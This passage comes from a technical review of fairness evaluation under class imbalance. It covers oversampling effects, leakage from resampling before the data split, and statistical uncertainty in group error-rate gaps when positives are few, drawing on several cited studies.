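In their own benchmark, Intharah and colleagues found that SMOTE's advantage over no resampling depended heavily on the metric. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of dataset-classifier combinations by G-mean, the geometric mean of the TPR and the specificity, but in only 49.7% by AUROC and 34.3% by AUPRC. When positives are rare, lowering the threshold tends to raise G-mean, whereas AUROC and AUPRC do not depend on a threshold. With the strong classifiers, tuning the threshold without resampling gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE.

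### Leakage from resampling before the split

Oversampling must come after the data are split into training and test sets. If it comes first, copies of the same person's record can end up in both.

Suppose a researcher balances the classes within each group of the running example by copying positives, then puts a random 20% of the rows in the test set. In group B, each positive appears nine times, so the chance that a positive test row has no copy in training is 0.2⁸, or about three in a million. In group A, 200 of the 400 positives appear twice and the rest once, so about 53% of positive test rows have a copy in training.

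A model that memorizes the positives in its training data and calls everyone else negative would then have a TPR of almost 100% in group B and about 53% in group A, but zero in both groups on new people. Leakage inflates results most where positives are rarest, so it can create a gap between groups or hide a real one.

Leakage from SMOTE is less obvious. If SMOTE is applied before the data are split, a synthetic case in the training set may lie close to the real test case it was made from, so the model trains on a near-copy of that case with its label.

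Resampling the whole dataset before splitting it is a common error. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of resampling in full and found the error in 46. After weighting by publication period, they estimate that 37% of applications contain it (95% interval 26% to 48%). AI agents coded the papers under written rules, and the authors checked a sample of the codes. The review also cites a 2021 study by Vandewiele and colleagues of research on predicting preterm birth. More than 20 papers had reported near-perfect results, which collapsed once the data were split before oversampling.

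### Fairness experiments that balance classes within groups

Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, proposed Fair-SMOTE, which adds synthetic cases until all four combinations of class label and protected attribute are the same size. They tested it on ten datasets and left the test data in their natural proportions.

With logistic regression on the Adult income data, SMOTE and Fair-SMOTE both raised the overall TPR from 0.42 to about 0.70 and the overall FPR from 0.07 to 0.25. But the TPR gap between men and women rose from 0.24 to 0.37 with SMOTE and fell to 0.02 with Fair-SMOTE.

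Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that ordinary class balancing damages fairness. On the Adult dataset, the TPR gap did grow under all four balancing methods they tried, but the average odds difference, which averages the TPR and FPR gaps, fell under three of them.

Besides balancing the data, Fair-SMOTE deletes every training case for which a model's prediction changes when the person's sex, race or age group is switched. In the original datasets, 3% to 19% of cases failed this test, so the improvement can't be credited to balancing alone.

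*Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* avoids that complication. Its method, Fair Oversampling, adds synthetic cases of the minority class within each group and deletes nothing. The study compares it with SMOTE and with Reweighing, which weights existing cases to equalize prevalence between the groups. The table shows the results for logistic regression on the Adult dataset.

| | Balanced accuracy | TPR gap, men and women | FPR gap, men and women |
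|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| SMOTE | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Fair Oversampling | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reweighing | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

These results fit the odds derivation. SMOTE multiplies everyone's odds by about 3.2, which has the same effect as lowering a shared threshold to 0.24. As in the running example, the TPR gap narrows and the FPR gap widens. Fair Oversampling multiplies the odds by about 2.3 for men and 8.2 for women, which is like lowering their thresholds to 0.30 and 0.11, respectively.

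Reweighing keeps the overall class ratio, with about 24% of the weight on high earners, yet it closes the gaps as well as Fair Oversampling does. The difference between men's and women's rates of high income therefore seems to matter more for these gaps than the overall rarity of high incomes.

The COMPAS results support the same conclusion. The classes are nearly balanced, at 1.22 to 1, so class imbalance cannot explain much of the gaps in TPR and FPR between the sexes. The average of the two gaps was 0.21 without any balancing and 0.23 with SMOTE. Fair Oversampling reduced it to 0.01 and Reweighing to 0.02.

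Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, found a similar pattern when a model learns from cases arriving one at a time. On Adult, balancing only the classes gave gaps between the sexes of 12 percentage points in TPR and 22 in FPR. Balancing classes and groups together gave gaps of 3 and 12 points. Their method also discards cases whose prediction changes with sex, so it has the same confound as Fair-SMOTE.

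### A hiring experiment with fixed selection rates

None of these comparisons includes an untreated model with a tuned threshold. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, controlled part of the threshold effect by selecting the same share of applicants with every model.

The researchers used data on 2,501 job applicants to a company. The company had passed 60% of white applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants to the next stage. The researchers added copies or synthetic versions of successful Black and Hispanic applicants' records to the training data, then trained models on questionnaires, interview transcripts or both. They trained 9,702 models, counting each split of the data separately.

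The measure was the adverse impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by another's. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of possible discrimination. With half of all applicants selected, the most accurate kind of model had a Black–white ratio of 0.72 when trained on the original data. Equalizing the pass rates in the training data raised it only to 0.75. The Hispanic–white ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.65, and accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%.

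The small effect makes sense because the models did not receive the applicants' race, so balancing could change how the models treated each group only through answers related to race. Hickman and colleagues avoided using race at the decision stage because they think this is probably illegal in the United States, but they expect changing the training data to be lawful.

In a separate condition, they also gave the three racial groups equal numbers of training cases. This typically raised the ratios by only about 0.01 more, so unequal group sizes explained little of the difference in selection rates. But the added copies had already increased the number of Black and Hispanic cases, which may have hidden some of the effect of group size.

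### Balancing racial groups in heart-failure data

Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, balanced the racial groups but not the classes. They trained models to predict which patients with heart failure would die in hospital, using 43,663 hospital stays from Boston or 23,566 from Stanford. They tested the models on 37,008 later stays at Stanford, in which 4% to 7% of each racial group died.

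Researchers tried four ways to give smaller groups more influence in training: weighting their records more heavily, duplicating them, creating synthetic records with SMOTE, and generating synthetic patients with a neural network. None of these consistently raised AUROC within the groups, and some lowered it.

Without balancing, the Stanford-trained models identified fewer than 5% of the deaths in every group. Balancing the groups can't be expected to raise that share much, since deaths stay about as rare in the training data. Weighting and copying patients raised the TPR of some groups by up to 3 percentage points in Boston-trained logistic regressions with a threshold of 0.5. Synthetic patients from the neural network raised it by 4 to 13 points in some Stanford-trained models. These gains disappeared when Kumar and Rose chose the threshold that maximized accuracy on the training data.

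A random forest was an exception. Weighting and duplicating training examples improved its precision and TPR for some groups by up to 15 points even with tuned thresholds, so group balancing can sometimes do more than shift the threshold. Thresholds tuned for accuracy are also a weak baseline when so few patients die, because the most accurate threshold may flag almost no one.

Kumar and Rose's simulations suggest that larger gains are possible when the features predict the outcome differently in the two groups. In that case, weighting examples, copying them and using SMOTE improved AUROC for the underrepresented group, because a model trained on the original data mainly learned the larger group's pattern. Balancing only added noise when the features predicted the outcome in the same way in both groups.

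### Why the effect on fairness is unsettled

Intharah and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for studies that measured gaps between groups both with and without oversampling. Of the five they found, four reported smaller gaps after oversampling and one reported mixed effects. They still consider the question unsettled because they searched only one database, all five studies were in health care, and miscalibration that differs between groups could cause harm even when the gaps shrink.

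The odds derivation shows how this could happen. The gap in error rates between groups can shrink while the difference in what the same score means grows. For example, an output of 50% might correspond to a 40% risk in one group and a 10% risk in another. Researchers who report only the error rates would count the change as an improvement.

### If balanced training removes the gap

If a gap between groups disappears after balanced training, it depended on something the procedure changed. This could be the cut-off, the prevalence in each group, the weight given to a small group or the cases the procedure deleted, so the result doesn't show that class imbalance had made the original model worse at recognizing one group's positives.

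In the running example, oversampling reduces the TPR gap from 30 points to zero, even though the original model already ranked both groups equally well and gave everyone their correct probability. Keeping that model and using separate group thresholds of 0.4 and 0.1 would give the same result. Retraining therefore doesn't settle whether the groups should share a threshold.

If the AUROC gap also shrinks, the model has become relatively better at ranking cases in the worse-served group, or worse at ranking cases in the other one. Comparing each group's AUROC before and after oversampling shows which happened. Only an improvement in the worse-served group supports the claim that the original training data had limited the model's performance on that group.

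### If the gap survives

If a gap between groups remains after oversampling, the class ratio in the training data was not the whole explanation for that model's gap. Class imbalance could still be a cause, because copies add no information. Suppose group B had only 20 positives. Including each one 49 times would balance them against 980 negatives, but the model would still have seen only 20 distinct positives. If it ranked group B poorly for that reason, the gap would remain even though the rarity of positives had caused it.

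The gap may also remain because the evaluator balanced the classes overall but not within each group. In the running example, overall balancing leaves a 21-point TPR gap, which comes entirely from the remaining difference in prevalence between groups. No kind of training balance removes the F1 gap in the example, because the test data keep their natural prevalence.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

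An evaluator can narrow down the cause by comparing the oversampled model with others that share some of its changes.

| Comparison | What a similar gap suggests |
|---|---|
| Original model with a lower shared threshold | Oversampling mainly moved the overall cut-off |
| Original model with a separate threshold for each group | Oversampling mainly moved the groups' cut-offs relative to each other |
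| Class weights with the same effect on the odds | Copies or synthetic cases added little beyond their weight |
| Weights that equalize prevalence between groups but keep the overall class ratio | The difference in prevalence matters more than class imbalance |
| Groups with equal numbers of training cases | Unequal group size explains little |

The first comparison is fair only if both models flag the same share of people, or have the same overall FPR, on validation data. Each comparison should also report AUROC and calibration within each group, since equal error rates can come from very different scores.

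Groups of equal size can have different numbers of positives. If group B has 100 positives and 900 negatives, and its AUROC is lower than group A's, the evaluator could test whether a shortage of positives explains the gap by training a model for group A on 100 randomly chosen positives and 900 cases drawn with replacement from its negatives. If group A's AUROC then falls to group B's level, the number of positives is a plausible cause. If it stays high, differences in the features, the labels or the case mix become more likely.

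Of the 110 applications of resampling that Intharah and colleagues read in full, 55 compared the resampled model with the same model trained without resampling, but only nine included class weights or a tuned threshold, and only two assessed calibration.

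## Few positive cases: noise, undefined values and inflated gaps

A shortage of positive cases also limits what an evaluator can learn from the test set. A metric computed on a sample differs by chance from its population value, and the error tends to be larger when the metric uses fewer cases. The TPR uses only positive cases, so it can be very uncertain even in a large group if few of its members are positive.

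### Standard errors in the running example

The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For the TPR it is

standard error = √[TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ number of positives].

In the running example, this gives √(0.16 ÷ 400) = 0.02 in group A and √(0.16 ÷ 100) = 0.04 in group B. The table compares the metrics, again assuming normally distributed scores for AUROC. The last column shows a smaller sample of 100 people with group B's prevalence.

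| Standard error of | Group A (400 positives, 600 negatives) | Group B (100 positives, 900 negatives) | Small sample (10 positives, 90 negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| FPR | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| Accuracy | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| F1 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.091 |
| AUROC | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.040 |

Groups A and B are the same size, and their accuracies are about equally certain. But the TPR and F1, which are calculated without true negatives, are about twice as uncertain in group B, which has 810 true negatives, as in group A.

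For AUROC, the rarer class sets a limit that holds whatever the distribution of scores:

standard error ≤ √[AUROC × (1 − AUROC) ÷ size of the rarer class].

If each of group B's 100 positives is matched with a different negative, the share of these 100 independent pairs that the classifier ranks correctly has exactly the standard error on the right. AUROC is the average of that share over all possible matchings, and averaging cannot increase the standard error, so the right-hand side is an upper limit. In group B this limit is 0.025, about twice the actual standard error. Adding negatives would hardly reduce the actual standard error, which would still be about 0.012 with an unlimited number of them.

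Copied cases add no information. If each of the 100 positives in group B appeared nine times, the formula for the standard error of the TPR would use 900 positives and give 0.013. But the classifier gets all nine copies of a case right or all nine wrong, so the true standard error is still 0.04.

### How large a gap chance produces

The standard error of a gap combines those of the two groups. For the TPR in the running example, it is √(0.02² + 0.04²) = 0.045. Although the true TPRs are equal, the measured ones would differ by about 0.036 on average, in either direction. With only ten positives in group B, the average gap would be about 0.10.

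Having few positives also makes real gaps hard to detect. With 400 positives in one group and 100 in the other, a conventional test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a TPR gap only if the true gap is about 12 or 13 points. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) audited simulated disease models across 15 patient characteristics, such as income and insurance. The size of a characteristic's error-rate gap was only moderately related to how often the gap was statistically significant (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the data could reliably detect raised the correlation to 0.78.

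Measuring a gap precisely takes even more data. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, consider two groups with TPRs of 95% and 90%. Prevalence is 20% in both groups, and the smaller group makes up a fifth of the data. An evaluator would need at least 96,000 labelled cases for a 95% chance of estimating the five-point gap to within one point. Only about 3,800 of those cases would be positives from the smaller group. When Ji and colleagues drew samples of 50 to 200 labelled cases from four real datasets, many of the estimated TPR gaps were two or three times the true gap, and many had the wrong sign.

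One proposed method also uses unlabelled cases, which are often plentiful. It learns from the labelled cases how the classifier's scores relate to outcomes in each group, then estimates how many of the unlabelled cases the classifier gets right. This reduced the error in experiments, but the estimates depend on learning that relationship accurately from few labels.

### Why summaries of many gaps are too high

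When an evaluator summarizes gaps by their size, chance errors inflate the result on average instead of canceling out. Suppose ten groups each have 100 positives and a true TPR of 0.80. The highest and lowest measured TPRs would differ by about 0.12 on average, although the true difference is zero.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into between five and 150 equal groups. All six summary measures they examined, including the largest difference, the average deviation and the variance across groups, overestimated the true disparity. The error grew with the number of groups, so a model could seem less fair by language than by age because the data contained more languages than age bands.

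For the variance, the expected error has a simple formula:

expected variance of measured values = true variance + average squared standard error.

An evaluator can therefore estimate the true variance by subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance. Suppose the measured TPRs in the running example were 0.82 in group A and 0.78 in group B. Their variance is 0.0008 and the average squared standard error is about 0.0010, so the estimate is negative and Lum and colleagues would set it to zero. With this many positives, chance alone would be expected to produce a gap of about four points.

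The correction must change when the evaluator uses bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The original sample already contains chance error, and resampling adds about as much again, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much from the estimate for each resample. They tested this "double correction" on 100 simulated groups, with either 50 people in every group or 10 to 90 people per group. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

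| True performance | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They also applied it to a model trained on the Adult income data. Only 0.9% of the test set belonged to the smallest racial group, and 0.1% to the oldest age group. The uncorrected intervals suggested clear differences in TPR by race and by age. With the double correction, both intervals included zero. The TPRs could still differ, since the smallest groups contain too few high earners to estimate their TPRs precisely.

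### Coarse, undefined and falsely perfect gaps

With very few positives, a TPR can take only a handful of values. If two groups have one positive each, each TPR must be 0 or 1, so the gap can only be −1, 0 or 1. If a group has no positives, its TPR is undefined, and recording it as zero can create an artificial gap.

Brzezinski and colleagues studied these effects without using any particular classifier. They listed all 553,270,671 ways of dividing 56 cases among the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives of two groups. They calculated six kinds of gap for each one and compared the gaps at different levels of class and group imbalance.

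| Gap in | Undefined when | Effect of very rare positives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or share flagged | A group has no members | Many possible values remain, and a gap of exactly zero becomes hardly more likely |
| TPR | A group has no positives | Few possible values, and zero becomes more likely |
| FPR | A group has no negatives | Little effect, because the problem arises when negatives are rare |
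| Precision | The classifier flags no one in a group | Few possible values, and zero becomes much more likely |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged cases that are negative) | The classifier flags everyone in a group | Few possible values, and zero becomes much more likely |

When one group was much larger than the other, the gaps in precision and negative predictive value also tended to favour one group, while the other four gaps stayed symmetrical.

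Brzezinski and colleagues then checked whether real classifiers behave this way. They drew subsets of 1,100 people from the Adult dataset, half of them women, and varied the share of high earners across 15 levels between 1% and 99%. This share was always the same for women and men, so differences in prevalence could not explain any gap. At each level, they trained and tested six types of classifier on 50 random splits.

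Gaps in accuracy and in the share of people flagged were the steadiest. The TPR gap varied widely when high earners were rare, and the FPR gap did so when they were very common. The gaps in precision and negative predictive value were even less steady, because they also depend on how many people the classifier flags. At the lowest share of high earners, a subset contained only 11 of them. A test set, a third of the subset, would have had about four, or two of each sex.

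### The assumption that every result is equally likely

The probabilities in the enumeration depend on treating all 553 million results as equally likely, which makes a group's TPR as likely to be 0 as 1. Real classifiers are rarely that bad. If each group has one positive, the TPR gap is zero in half of the possible results. For a classifier with a true TPR of 0.80 in both groups, the gap would be zero 68% of the time.

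Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. They chose it because it favours no dataset or classifier, and because classifiers sometimes perform very badly, for instance after a sudden change in the data. They also note that using only 56 cases may exaggerate how often gaps are undefined or zero. Neither limitation affects which values are possible or when a gap is undefined, and the Adult experiment supports the general pattern without relying on the assumption.

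### Why a steady gap can be uninformative

Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that gaps in accuracy and in the share flagged are the most reliable for imbalanced data. These gaps are reliable in the sense that they vary little between samples, but the study's results show why a steady gap can be useless. When 1% of people were high earners, the random forest classifier found only 3% of them on average, compared with 83% when the classes were balanced. Like the majority-class rule, such a classifier can still be about 99% accurate for both sexes, which keeps the accuracy gap close to zero in every sample.

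If two groups have the same prevalence and specificity, the accuracy gap between them is the prevalence multiplied by the TPR gap. At a prevalence of 1%, a classifier that found every positive in one group and none in the other would have an accuracy gap of one percentage point.

How much chance error matters depends on the size of the effect. If the TPR in group B dropped from 0.80 to 0.40, the drop would be about eight times the standard error of the new TPR. Accuracy would fall from 0.89 to 0.85, or about 3.5 times its standard error. The TPR is noisier than accuracy, but it shows this failure much more clearly.

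### Tiny groups in a COMPAS evaluation

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a tool that sets a separate threshold for each group to make outcomes more equal. Before the tool was applied, one COMPAS model had an equalized-odds gap (the largest difference in TPR or FPR between any two groups) of 1.000, the worst possible value. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set lowered the gap to 0.296.

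The groups removed were seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, out of 1,235 people. Any rate for a single person is either 0 or 1, so it will often be the highest or lowest of any group. Four of the six gaps reported for COMPAS in the share flagged are sevenths (0.571, 0.857 and 0.714 twice), as one would expect when comparing seven people with one.

Including the tiny groups also changed whether the tool appeared to help. With all groups included, it seemed to increase the gap in the share flagged by a logistic regression model from 0.545 to 0.714. With only the larger groups, it reduced the gap from 0.385 to 0.187. Across all the datasets, Narla found that the tool helped in nine of the 14 cases with large initial gaps, or 13 of 14 after excluding small groups from COMPAS and a census dataset.

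### Few deaths in larger hospital groups

A minimum group size of 30 people does not guarantee enough positive cases. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict deaths in intensive care on 4,400 hospital stays, 494 of which ended in death. They divided patients into 30 intersectional groups, each defined by a combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups had between 1 and 101 deaths, with a median of 5.

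One group consisted of 106 Black women whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid. The model had a TPR of 0.40 for them, compared with 0.94 for Black women on Medicare. Only five of the 106 died, so the TPR of 0.40 means the model identified two of the five deaths. A 95% Wilson interval, a method suited to small counts, runs from 0.12 to 0.77. The FPR for the same women was 0.19, with a narrower interval of 0.12 to 0.28 because it is based on 101 survivors. For the women on Medicare, the TPR interval is 0.74 to 0.99. The model may well perform differently for the two groups, but the evidence is weak, given that this contrast was picked from so many groups.

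High TPRs can be just as misleading. Of the 17 groups with at least five deaths, six had a perfect TPR, and four of those six had eight or fewer deaths. In a group with five deaths, a model with a true TPR of 0.80 would identify all five about a third of the time.

Al Noman and colleagues base their main comparison on groups with at least 100 patients and at least five deaths. This is better than setting only a minimum group size, but it still includes the 106 women. The differences in false positive rate are more convincing. Among patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other", the rate ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 across four groups, each with 90 to 180 survivors.

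### Tests that adapt to group size

Many auditors call a gap unfair if it exceeds a fixed limit, such as 0.1, whether a group has ten members or 10,000. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) replace the limit with a statistical test. They developed it mainly to compare the share of each group given a favourable prediction with the share among everyone else.

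Their procedure first counts favourable and unfavourable predictions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a standard test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible and then uses the data to revise how plausible each one is. For a TPR gap, it counts identified and missed positives instead. The running example would need the Bayesian version, because the classifier misses only 20 positives in group B.

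A group of two girls in the Adult data shows most clearly why a second method is needed. The standard 95% interval for their gap runs from −0.204 to −0.192. It looks extremely precise because the formula estimates chance variation from the group's own predictions, and that estimate is zero when the predictions are all the same. Bootstrapping gives the same interval, since resampling two identical predictions can only reproduce them. The Bayesian interval, −0.190 to 0.488, is wide enough to reflect the uncertainty of a sample of two.

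Bootstrapping AUROC has a related weakness when a group has few positives. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) skips resamples that contain only one class, because AUROC is undefined for them. In a large group with a single positive, about 37% of resamples would contain no positives. In the rest, every positive would be a copy of the same case, so the interval would not reflect uncertainty about how the classifier ranks other positives.

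Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If a classifier gives an unfavourable prediction to half of all people, at least nine members of a group of ten must get one for the group's disadvantage to be significant. If it gives one to 90% of all people, the group must have at least 35 members, even if every member gets one. Detecting a significant gap in TPR requires a larger group still, because TPR is calculated only from the positives.

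This problem affects many groups in practice. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared how well two types of model ranked patients in clinical subgroups. Only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough data for an adequate test, and the largest estimated difference had substantial uncertainty.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the test into a score by counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If a gap of 0.15 has an interval from 0.06 to 0.24, it counts as 0.06, and if the interval includes zero, it counts as zero. The overall score is the average across groups. This prevents a few tiny groups from dominating the result, but a group with too little data to test counts as zero, just like a group that the model serves equally well.

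### Dropping small groups or leaving them unresolved

Excluding small groups makes the remaining comparisons more stable, but nobody checks how the model treats the people excluded. Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalize already marginalized groups. If an evaluation instead includes every group and reports only the largest gap, one person can determine the overall result, as the COMPAS example shows.

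One compromise, proposed by Kearns and colleagues, is to multiply each gap by the group's share of the data, which gives small groups less weight. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) objects that this sets a lower standard of fairness for small groups. If the limit on the weighted gap is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the data can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member. The rule also discourages data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for one group. The weighted gap is 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 if it makes up 20%, so the same model looks 20 times worse after the developer collects more data on that group.

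Himmelreich and colleagues suggest instead requiring a minimum level of performance for every group, and describe two ways to test for it. The "optimist" assumes that the model is good enough unless the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist" assumes that it is not. If the required TPR is 0.70, Group B, with a measured TPR of 0.80 and 100 positives, passes both tests. With the same TPR but ten positives, it would pass only the optimist's. The group of 106 women, with a TPR of 0.40, would also pass the optimist's test, because five deaths are too few to rule out a true TPR of 0.70.

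The choice between the tests determines who is disadvantaged by missing data. Under the optimist's test, a developer can pass because too few people were tested. The pessimist's test would block a good model until someone collects more data. This may be reasonable for a system that decides on detention, but harmful if it delays a useful medical tool.

When comparing groups, an evaluator can leave tiny groups out of the maximum gap but still list them, with their numbers of positives and negatives and an interval for each rate. If a group's interval is too wide to support a conclusion, the evaluator can record the group as unresolved rather than fair. The evaluator can also calculate how much more data is needed. If the true TPR for the group of 106 women were 0.80, reducing its standard error to 0.05 would require data on 64 deaths. At the group's death rate, that means about 1,360 patients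 from the group, roughly 13 times as many as the study had.
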